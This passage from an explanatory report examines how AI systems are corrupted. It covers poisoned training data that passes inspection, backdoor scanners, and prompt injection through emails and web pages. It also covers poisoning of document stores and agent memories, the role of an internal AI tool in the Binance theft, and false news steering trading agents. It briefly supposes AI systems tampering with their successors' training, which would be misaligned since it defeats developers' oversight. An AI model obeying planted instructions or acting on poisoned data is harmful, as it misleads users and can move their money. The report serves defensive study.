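Employees of AI companies come next. They already have access and know where monitoring is weak, although they risk prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about senior executives, who can override security rules and pass off unusual access as a business need. Terrorist groups might well try to poison public data but would probably lack the skill to succeed. The list also includes AI systems with goals of their own, which might tamper with the training of their successors.

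The list excludes criminals because ransomware and theft earn them more money for less technical work. This ranking is a judgement about motives, as there are no statistics on attempts. It is reasonable for attacks on training data, since an attacker has to wait months for a model that may never learn the intended behaviour. But the flaws in the scenario give access to banks' payment systems, which criminals would value as much as spies would, so a criminal group that learned of the trigger might use a backdoor that a state had paid for.

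### Poison that inspectors miss

An attacker could also poison post-training data. Banerjee and Aarne think this would usually require an insider, because most of these data are private. An insider could study the company's filters before writing the poisoned examples. The company might also check post-training data less carefully than data from the open web.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested whether inspecting training data would catch such poisoning. They told one model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to thousands of everyday requests. They removed the answers in which their filters found any sign of the subject and trained other models on the rest. One example left in the United Kingdom data converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°".

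OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still picked up the preference. When the team asked it to name its favourite things, it named the hidden subject in 33% to 80% of answers, depending on the subject. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

Next, the team gave an AI judge a full description of the attack, including the subject, and asked it to remove the poisoned examples. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of them, about the rate at which such filters flag clean data by mistake. After training on the remaining examples, GPT-4.1 still named the subject in 22% to 66% of answers. Having another model rewrite every example worked better but did not remove the preference. In one case, it cut the rate from 78% to 24% in a smaller version of GPT-4.1. The researchers suspect that the preference is transmitted through slight patterns of wording that different models associate with the same subject. They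 have not identified these patterns, so they can't tell an inspector what to look for.

Inspection can catch some poisoned data that looks harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that a model can generalize from individually harmless examples to a behaviour none of them contains. For example, training on facts about Adolf Hitler led a model to take on his persona. Banerjee and Aarne write that they know of no technique for detecting backdoors planted this way. But when Draganov and colleagues gave two of Betley's datasets to judges with inside knowledge, the judges caught every poisoned example with almost no false alarms. A simpler check for unusual word frequencies caught all the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other.

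In the main *Phantom Transfer* tests, every example in the training set was poisoned, and in the backdoor version half were. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, while the 250-document experiment found the opposite. An attacker would therefore need to control a large part of a post-training dataset, which an insider or a data supplier might do but a stranger on the web could not. The tests also planted preferences rather than flaws in code. They are strong evidence that a poisoned dataset can pass an informed inspection, but much weaker evidence that someone could build the scenario's coding agent this way.

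Lamerton and Roger had more success with inspection. An AI monitor detected their poisoned conversations even when these made up only about 3% of the data, although it made more mistakes at that level. The monitor could recognize them because they openly encouraged extreme acts. A developer that relied only on inspecting its data would catch this attack but miss the one in *Phantom Transfer*.

### Examining a finished model

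If the data look clean, the developer can still examine the model. Asking it questions gives mixed results. In *Phantom Transfer*, direct questions made an AI judge suspicious of models with a plain preference in every test, compared with 30% of tests on clean models. The questions worked far less well when the preference depended on a trigger. In a 2025 exercise led by Samuel Marks, some teams hid an objective in a model and others looked for it. Direct questioning found nothing, but methods that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objective.

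Microsoft built a scanner on this principle. The company's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that poisoned models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text, cuts it into possible triggers and measures how the model reacts to each. A real trigger draws an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes its output much more predictable. According to Matsuoka, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in twenty.

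The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft names insecure code, which the agent in the scenario writes, as a harder case because the model writes something different each time. Some backdoors may also leave little memorized text to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) ran the scanner's memory test on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak traces.

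Their own method needs no memorized text. They train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary requests, then look for other requests on which the two still differ. This produces a ranked list of suspicious requests for a person to read, so the method has no simple detection rate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the lists for eight models with backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random ordering scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The test requests included a few that the researchers deliberately chose to be close to the triggers, and an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor might not think to include any.

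Results for other detectors depend heavily on test conditions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), several older detectors caught a simple trigger reliably but did little better than chance on a complex one, which a new method caught almost perfectly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports on a detector that reads a model's parameters. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models because those two had undergone slower training than the models used to set its threshold. A correction removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 poisoned models in that test. A company that changes its training methods with every release would need to keep checking for this kind of error.

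Scanners like these require access to the model's files, and Microsoft tested its own scanner only on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Most customers of a commercial coding agent use it over the internet and don't have its files. In practice, only the developer, or a government it gives access to, could scan the agent on their behalf.

### Cheaper ways into the same software

One could accept all of this and still doubt that a state would bother to poison pretraining data. Banerjee and Aarne themselves call it a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control which documents get through the filters or what the model learns from them. An ordinary supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a component or tool that many firms install, is quicker, and the attacker can test it beforehand.

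Matsuoka lists several recent cases that involved coding tools. Someone used a compromised credential to put a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, and only a syntax error stopped it from working. A self-copying program called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through shared software packages and stole passwords. Malware in Nx, a popular development tool, used the coding agents already on victims' computers to search for sensitive files. But he found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model.

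Firms also review and test code before they use it, whoever wrote it, but agents are straining this process. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that after they adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The revisions suggest that reviewers are still catching problems, but the longer reviews give managers a reason to approve changes with little scrutiny or leave the checking to AI. Tests also often miss the kind of flaws in the scenario, such as errors that occur only when two operations happen in a particular order.

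One advantage of a poisoned agent over a poisoned package is that it would last longer. When researchers find a malicious package, they publish its name and firms delete it, but an undiscovered backdoor in a model keeps adding flaws to new programs for as long as people use the model. This might appeal to a state preparing for a conflict years away, but for almost any more immediate goal, the sceptic is probably right that stealing a password is a better use of effort.

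Firms could reduce both risks by having a model from another company review what their agent writes. Banerjee recommends this because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised several AI companies at once. But the rival models must be good enough to spot a subtle flaw, and he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others.

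## Poisoned documents read by working AI agents, and the Binance theft

Text that an agent reads while working can mislead it, even if all its training data was clean. Suppose a company has an agent go through emails from suppliers and pay the invoices that are due. The model receives the developer's rules, the company's request and the emails as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give a request more weight than the text of a document, but this learned behavior can fail. If an email contains an instruction to forward the company's price list to an outside address, the agent may treat that as part of its task.

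This is called prompt injection. Someone with no authority over a model places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them. Zhang and colleagues see it as a consequence of how companies now use models. Strangers cannot write to a chatbot that reads only its user's questions, and the worst it can produce is bad text. Once the same model reads outside data and operates tools, a stranger's sentence can lead to a payment or a deleted file. Zhang and colleagues argue that defences designed for chatbots do not carry over to models used this way.

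An attack through a poisoned document may not require any mistake by the victim. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and if Copilot later looked up that email while answering an unrelated question, it could leak internal company data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

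### Commands, false facts and false memories

An injected command usually stops working when the agent moves on to another task. Contamination lasts longer in a document store, the collection of files that a retrieval system searches. A false document there can cause harm without containing a command. If a page gives the wrong bank account for a supplier, even an agent that ignores every instruction in its documents will pay the wrong account, because its job is to use the facts in them.

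Many agents also save notes about their users and past tasks in a memory. If an email causes an agent to save a false note that the finance director has approved all payments to a certain supplier, the note could affect the agent's work months after the email is gone. Researchers also use the term "poisoning" for attacks on document stores and memories, although these attacks don't change the training data.

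Matsuoka points out that a false entry of this kind can work like a backdoor, because an agent's behaviour depends on its memory, its documents and the software around it as well as its parameters. In *AgentPoison*, a 2024 experiment, researchers poisoned less than 0.1% of the entries in agents' memories or document stores. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average and hardly changed the agents' ordinary performance. Scanning the model's parameters would not reveal the poisoned entries, and replacing the model would not remove them.

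### Five documents among millions

The best-known experiment on document stores is *PoisonedRAG* (2024) by Zou, Geng and colleagues. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of retrieved documents. The retrieval program converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, ranks the documents by how similar their numbers are to the question's, and passes the top few to the model. A planted document therefore has to rank highly for the expected question and then lead the model to give the false answer, and Zou and colleagues wrote documents that did both.

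When attackers planted five documents per question in stores holding millions of texts, the system gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. In one store of about 2.7 million texts, the five made up roughly 0.0002% of the total, but the system passed only five documents to the model, so the planted ones could fill every place. Adding unrelated documents to the store would not have weakened the attack, because the system would not have passed them to the model.

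*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and found that they were much less effective when the document store contained more genuine text about the question. Genuine text also protects chatbots from propaganda on well-covered subjects. However, the seven defences that the paper tested did not give reliable protection, and agents were vulnerable as well as simple question-answering systems. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks succeeded with one planted document per question.

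The models in the original experiment, such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, are several generations old, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to current systems. A newer model is probably better at detecting documents that contradict its training data, but that won't help with a supplier's bank details, which weren't in that data. The company that runs the document store is in a better position to prevent the attack, by restricting who can add documents and recording where each one came from. This is harder when the agent searches the open web, where nobody controls who publishes.

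### How contamination persists and spreads

An attacker may be able to write to an agent's memory just by using the agent. In an attack called MINJA (2025), researchers sent an agent a series of ordinary-looking requests. The agent saved the requests and its answers as examples of how to do its work, then followed these bad examples when other people made requests. Under ideal conditions, including a nearly empty memory, more than 95% of the attempts to plant an entry succeeded, and about 70% of the attacks then had the intended effect. A 2026 follow-up, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found the attack far less effective on medical-records agents whose memory already held genuine entries.

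Agents that exchange messages could also pass an instruction on to one another. As in an epidemic, the instruction keeps spreading if each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average. In a company with two kinds of agent, one that reads email and one that manages servers, each affected agent might pass the instruction to an average of 0.6 agents of its own kind and 0.5 of the other. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they could, because each affected agent would pass the instruction to an average of 1.1 others. In Matsuoka's version of this calculation, the combined figure is 1.092, and restrictions on messages between agents and on what they store reduce it to 0.381. He made up the inputs, so the calculation doesn't estimate how likely such an outbreak is.

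It does suggest why cleanup would be difficult. Deleting the original email leaves the copies in agents' memories. A company that restores its systems from a backup may also restore the contaminated memories, and it may have no clean copy left if the agents had permission to change the backups.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Because the theft involved one of the company's internal AI tools, it has become a prominent example of the danger of giving AI systems access to valuable things. Binance published the findings of its investigation five days later. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), a report for the news site The Record, describes an operation that began in June.

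An engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer clicked on a malicious search engine advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers knew the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

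In September the hackers approached a second engineer through a genuine recruitment site. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that someone posing as a project director arranged interviews with a made-up company, and that its "HR representative" shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. Near the end of the second interview, the engineer was told to download a test assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malicious code that ran during setup and replaced part of a development tool with a version the hackers could control. Binance's security software did not detect it. Accounts differ on the interview's format. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) says it was conducted by text message, while *Binance says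 a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a video call with the supposed chief executive.

On 20 October, the hackers used this engineer's computer to get into the internal AI tool, then used the tool to take over the computers of two more engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token that let its holder install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the hackers logged on to the other engineer's computer, used the stolen token to install their own program, and ran it against the service that authorizes transfers from Binance's wallets.

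The first transfers took four minutes and moved almost $400 million. Binance received an alert and began to investigate, but the hackers then moved $1.4 billion in bitcoin. Its staff had no procedure for cancelling the hackers' access and had to devise one during the attack. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the thefts were still going on nearly four hours after they began. Binance and other companies froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and Binance promised to reimburse its customers in full.

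The FBI blamed North Korea two days after the theft. *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (Condon, 2026) reports that the bureau named a group known as TraderTraitor, which it also holds responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The US Secret Service agreed. North Korea denied any involvement and called the accusation absurd. The method fits the attribution, since Binance says it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, some of which used fake job offers. An earlier report, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), cites an estimate by the analytics company Chainalysis that suspected North Korean hackers have taken more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021, and a former FBI deputy director says that such thefts pay for weapons of mass destruction.

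### Was contaminated data the way in?

Nothing published so far shows that the Binance theft involved poisoned documents read by an AI agent. The hackers got in with tampered programs, which the engineers' computers ran directly. The attack therefore compromised the integrity of software rather than of data for a model, and it didn't require any AI system to read or rely on false information.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques but has not explained how the tool helped them reach the other computers. They may simply have used it with the second engineer's permissions, for example to run commands on colleagues' machines. They may have altered its code. Or they may have planted text that the tool or other engineers' agents then read, which would make this a case of prompt injection or memory poisoning. Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls,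 which would make sense in all three cases. It has already changed its account once, after initially blaming a single laptop. It has hired a security company to check its findings, and that review could settle the question, although the hackers destroyed many of their traces.

Some reporters give AI a larger role than the evidence supports. Landymore blames "vibe coding" (having an AI model write software from a plain description) in the headline. The first engineer was installing a tool for that purpose, but a tampered installer for any other program would have done the same damage. Constantin first credits the AI tool with control of the wallets, but details later in the article show that gaining control required stolen credentials.

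Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, makes a more careful argument in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considers the victim's own AI the only new element in the attack. The other steps were a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". He says most cybersecurity experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models, but few have asked what hackers can do with the AI tools companies use.

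Segal's company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, so he benefits from attention to fake interviews, but his main advice costs almost nothing to follow. He tells engineers to run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Employers should also promise not to punish anyone who reports a mistake made while looking for another job, because otherwise an employee who suspects a trap has good reason to keep quiet.

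The theft is therefore weak evidence about poisoned documents, but better evidence that an internal AI tool can connect computers that should be separate, however the hackers used the tool.

### Text planted to win customers

The evidence is clearer for text planted by businesses that want assistants to recommend them. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Along with the request for a summary, some of the buttons sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In two months the researchers found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. They counted attempts, so it is unknown how many recommendations changed. If an attempt works, the visitor may get slanted advice weeks later in a conversation about something else.

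Nikkei reported in July 2025 that 17 research papers from 14 institutions also contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to rate them highly. Some of the people involved defended the text as a trap for reviewers who used AI to assess papers, which journals and conferences often forbid.

A document can sway an AI system without hidden instructions. In December 2024, The Guardian tested ChatGPT's search function on a made-up product page that contained negative reviews. A hidden instruction to be favourable made the assessment entirely positive, but hidden text that only praised the product could also sway it. In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his website ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. No other source covered the subject he had chosen, and much the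 same is true of a small company selling an obscure product.

Companies that run assistants can block hidden instructions and require a user's consent before saving anything to memory. Ordinary false praise is harder to stop because it looks like advertising and much of it is legal.

### What the defences achieve

Many defences try to recognize malicious text before the model acts on it, or train the model to ignore it, but their published success rates can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. The original tests had used a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Models have improved since then, but an attacker can still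 keep rewriting a document until one version gets past a company's filter.

A stronger approach separates trusted from untrusted text. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the emails and documents but can't use any tools, and only extracts the details the plan needs. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, records where each detail came from, and checks it against security rules before every action. An instruction in an email can't add a step, because the model that writes the plan never receives the email. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection.

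That drawback is modest, but the guarantee covers only commands, not facts. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the invoice gives the wrong account number, the plan is correct but the money still goes to the wrong place. The provenance record helps because a rule could block any payment to an account number that came from an email. The design is poorly suited to tasks whose steps depend on what a document says, such as "do whatever the client asks for in this message".

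Companies can also limit what an agent can do. In 2025, Meta proposed a rule of thumb that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. The agent that pays invoices has all three, so a person should supervise it. But according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), a service that Binance launched two months before the theft lets AI agents trade on customers' accounts with no built-in limit on losses, and leaves customers to set limits on their subaccounts. An agent misled by a false document could lose everything it has access to.

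Human approval is the usual safeguard for payments, but it works only if the approver is attentive. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but someone who approves requests all day is likely to miss a harmful one. Companies can ask less often by requiring approval only for large payments and new recipients. The approver also needs an independent source to check against. Reading an account number on a screen achieves little if the agent copied it from the false invoice, but calling the supplier on a number the company already had would catch the fraud.

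Matsuoka recommends enforcing permissions outside the agent, protecting backups from it, and recording the source of everything the agent keeps in memory, because scanning the model or filtering its input would each leave other routes of attack open. These safeguards don't help if the same stolen credentials can bypass them. At Binance, the hackers used a valid key and the company's own signing service, and alerts about the first large transfers did not stop the later ones. A separate system that required a second person to approve unusually large transfers might have limited the loss, whether or not the AI tool had read anything false.

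## False news and automated financial markets

A program that trades on the news, like an agent that pays invoices, is vulnerable because its job is to act on information from strangers. False reports in 2013 and 2025 each moved the whole US stock market before anyone with authority could deny them.

### The hacked tweet of April 2013

At 1:07:50 pm on 23 April 2013, a tweet from the Associated Press's account falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, had taken over the account. The Justice Department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes the charges US prosecutors later brought.

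The Dow Jones index lost about 1% within minutes. KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, lost $136.5 billion in value. AP told its wire subscribers that hackers had sent the tweet, the White House denied the story, and prices recovered about as fast as they had fallen.

It is still unclear whether a person or a program sold first. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blames a program that scanned news for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House", possibly at a small firm. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought that people sold first and that programs designed to follow price movements then joined in. He told Fortune (*Tweet retreat*, 2013) that the first high-speed trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, while most trading programs respond within milliseconds. The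 delay is decent evidence for his view, though it does not rule out a slow program. In both accounts, automated selling made the fall faster.

Some firms avoided the crash altogether. According to Rogow, their programs also checked whether other verified sources carried the story and whether the wider market was moving. When nothing confirmed the tweet, the programs stopped trading.

### The false headline of April 2025

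By Monday 7 April 2025, US stocks had been falling for days because of new tariffs. The table gives a timeline of the false headline that morning, in New York time, based on Czopek (2025), *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, and NPR (2025), *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | A Fox News presenter asks White House adviser Kevin Hassett about a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett answers that the president will decide. |
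| 10:09 | Stocks start to rise. |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about a thousand followers, posts that Hassett said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers and no connection with Bloomberg News, repeats the claim. |
| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear. At about the same time, CNBC presenters use the claim to explain the rally. The channel then shows it in a banner, and Reuters publishes it, citing CNBC. |
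| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary has called the story "fake news". |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it. |

Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing in about half an hour. NPR cites a calculation that stock values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. Reuters withdrew its story, and the S&P 500 ended the day down 0.2%. NBC News reported that many investors use software that reads headlines for signals to buy or sell, but did not estimate how much of the buying came from such software.

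Axios attributes the headline to one person's misreading of Hassett's answer. That is the most likely explanation, but nobody has traced the headline's source. Stocks rose two minutes before the first known post, and Hammer Capital said it was repeating a headline that trading desks were already passing around.

The people who run Walter Bloomberg said the rising market had helped convince them that the headline was credible, but the rumour itself had set off the rally. A program that required several sources, like those that escaped the 2013 crash, might well have accepted this story, because by the time Reuters published, the story seemed to have three sources, although all three traced back to the same unverified headline.

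One episode was an attack and the other apparently a mistake, but in both an unconfirmed claim reached traders who stood to lose money by checking it first. AP could have protected its account better, and CNBC could have called the White House before showing the banner. Traders can also wait for confirmation, but they will then trade late whenever the news is true.

### What false news does to trading agents

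Language models are now used for trading alongside older automated programs. The broker Robinhood lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts and reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

In a second paper, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), Wang and Saxena tested attacks by someone who can only post text in public. Their agent received prices, market indicators and news about a stock, then chose to buy, sell or hold. The researchers added a false item to the news and counted the attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. Over about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, most of them made by OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model, false news succeeded 62% of the time. Text that tried to give the agent new instructions succeeded 14% of the time.

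Two false reports of about 30 words each worked in every trial on all 15 stocks. One claimed that police had arrested the company's chief executive, and the other that its finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. In a smaller test on one stock, the arrest story stopped working when the researchers removed either its named source or its urgent wording, even though the claim was the same. Someone writing a false report can easily add both. Surrounding the false report with up to 240 other headlines did not weaken the attack, but those headlines were general market news and none contradicted the false report.

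GPT-4o-mini is an old model, which the team chose because a trading agent has to be fast and cheap. Some newer models did better, though not well. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks. It ignored the arrest story when it owned no shares in the company, but often acted on it when it did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disregarded every false item that arrived in a separate block marked as adversarial, but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. On those headlines, GPT-4o-mini changed 60% of its decisions, and two other newer models did worse, with GPT-4.1-mini changing 70% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%.

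False news can change a trading agent's decisions without losing it money. The researchers replayed two months of real prices for an agent with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of credit. A single false item had little financial effect. False good news every day left the agent $1,309 better off on average than one that had read no false news, largely because one stock rose a lot, while false bad news left it $309 worse off. The attacker could choose which way the agent traded, but the agent's gain or loss depended on how prices moved.

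*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found clearer harm from fake news. It replayed one October on the US stock market for agents that started with $5,000 and could choose from about 100 Nasdaq stocks, many of them in technology. An agent that chose its own tools and steps gained 7.81% without news and 11.59% with genuine news. With fake news added, it gained 5.26%, less than with no news at all. An agent that followed a fixed procedure gained 5.83% despite the fake news, but it kept only about 27% of its money in stocks, so it had less to lose. The test covered a single month and left out trading fees, and another month could have turned out differently.

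The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes two further experiments. In one, researchers altered a single day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text, which cut annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 in the worst case. In the other, which used Bitcoin data, an attacking program rewrote its fake news based on how the trading agent reacted. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% changed the trade.

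All these experiments contaminated operational data. None of them poisoned a model's training data to influence its trades.

### Why shared feeds matter

One misled investor hardly affects a market, because others who know better will trade against the mistake. This correction fails when investors have all read the same false news.

Suppose ten traders each use a different news feed, and ten others share one. Every feed has a 10% chance of carrying a false alarm on a given day, and each trader who reads a false alarm sells $1 million of shares. Mistaken sales average $1 million a day in both groups. If buyers can absorb $4 million of sales before the price drops sharply, at least five traders with separate feeds would have to be wrong on the same day to cause a drop, which happens about one day in 600. With a shared feed, all ten traders try to sell at once, and this happens one day in ten.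 An attacker would also have to corrupt only one feed to cause a drop, instead of five.

Separate feeds help less if similar models read them, since the models may misread the same report in the same way. A common formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the size of the group and *r* is the average correlation between its members' errors. Ten traders with unrelated errors count as ten, and ten with identical errors count as one. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. By this formula, that would mean a correlation of about 0.68.

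*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also measured how such correlation could affect prices. Three recent low-cost models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, each sold an entire holding after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cost Emulex, a US technology company, $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then built a simulated market with agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because they all sold everything within one decision cycle. In a simulated crash the size of the 2010 "flash crash", with no false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%.

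The figure of 400 depends on how large the agents are relative to the simulated market, so it is a poor guide to real exchanges. A rough estimate can instead start from the two-month replay, in which each false item led the agent to trade about $16,000 of stock. If all 150,000 Robinhood agent accounts did that at once, they would trade about $2.4 billion. The US market as a whole could absorb that easily, but the market for a small company's shares could not. Real accounts vary in size, and because their agents follow different stocks and feeds, one false report would probably reach only a fraction of them.

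### Supervisors and safeguards

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, investigated trades made just before and after the 2013 tweet, according to Nextgov's *Commission plans response to market-moving Twitter hack* (2013). Its chairman, Gary Gensler, said the hoax underlined the need to look at rules for automated trading. Bart Chilton, another commissioner, argued in *Meltdown Moments* (2013) that regulators needed tools to restrain high-speed traders. He thought these traders had probably made money as prices fell and again as they recovered, while others sold at a loss and could not buy back in time.

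Officials now worry more about AI agents that behave alike. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on a US House committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and herding by AI agents. Wang and Saxena also cite warnings from regulators and economists that shared models and data sources make firms act alike. These warnings are mainly about herding itself, and poisoned data is only one possible trigger.

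Trading halts are the best-known safeguard. US exchanges stop the whole market only when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, so neither episode triggered a halt. Exchanges also pause trading in individual stocks after sharp moves, but in the simulation the pause for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. Two other controls did prevent the crash: an automatic freeze on orders that required no input from the model, and a fixed loss limit enforced outside the model.

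Few published designs include such controls. None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed described a way to halt trading without going through the model. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of those enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. But those seven could not place real orders, so their code is weak evidence of what brokers and funds run.

How well several models protect against false news depends on how they are arranged. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, false news succeeded 75% of the time against a single agent. That fell to 9% when three AI analysts reported to a fourth model, which compared their assessments before the trader acted. When three analysts debated instead, false news succeeded 74% of the time, because the discussion produced an apparent consensus around the false story.

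A fund can also wait for confirmation before trading. In 2025, 22 minutes passed between the first known post and the White House denial on CNBC. A fund that waited that long would have avoided the false rally, but would have missed most of the profit had the announcement been genuine. Capping the size of any trade based on an unconfirmed report is a less costly compromise, because the fund can still react to real news while limiting its losses from a hoax.

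### Brief moves and uncertain profits

Prices corrected within minutes in both cases, and investors who did not trade in that time lost no money. Hunsader said that nobody "really gets killed" in such crashes, though there are "a lot of paper cuts". Some people who bought during the false rally may have made money, because Trump announced a real 90-day tariff pause for most countries two days later.

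Making money from false news is also hard. An attacker needs capital and a brokerage account, and has to place trades before the false story appears. Those trades leave records, and the CFTC looked for such trades in 2013. Poisoning a model's training data would be an even worse plan, because the attacker would have to keep money committed for months without knowing whether the model would learn the false belief or which funds would use it. A thief would do better to steal assets directly, as the Binance hackers did.

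A state that uses false news to disrupt markets doesn't need to profit from it. The hackers of 2013 supported a government, and their false tweet moved the market without any trading by them. Such an attack would do the most damage when investors are already nervous, as they were in April 2025, and when the people who could deny the story are slow to respond.

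## Falsified position signals and military decision systems

States already falsify, on a large scale, the satellite signals that ships and aircraft use to determine their positions. Those positions also feed software used to track ships, enforce sanctions and recommend military targets.

### How a receiver accepts a false position

GPS, the US system, is the best-known satellite navigation system. A receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites, converts each delay into a distance, and uses the distances to calculate its position. The signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, and most civilian receivers cannot confirm that a satellite sent them.

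Jamming drowns satellite navigation signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position and the crew usually notices at once. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position and displays it as normal. The *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes spoofing as the greater safety risk for this reason.

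UT Austin describes an early demonstration from 2013, when its researchers took control of a yacht's navigation off Italy. They worked on board, at the invitation of the people running the yacht, and sent faint counterfeit signals towards its antennas that slowly overpowered the real ones.

A spoofed ship also misleads the ships near it. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course through an automatic identification system (AIS), which takes the position from the ship's satellite receiver. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains that spoofed ships in the strait were broadcasting their false positions to the electronic charts of everyone nearby. AIS messages also carry no proof of origin, so someone with a transmitter can broadcast a position for a ship that does not exist.

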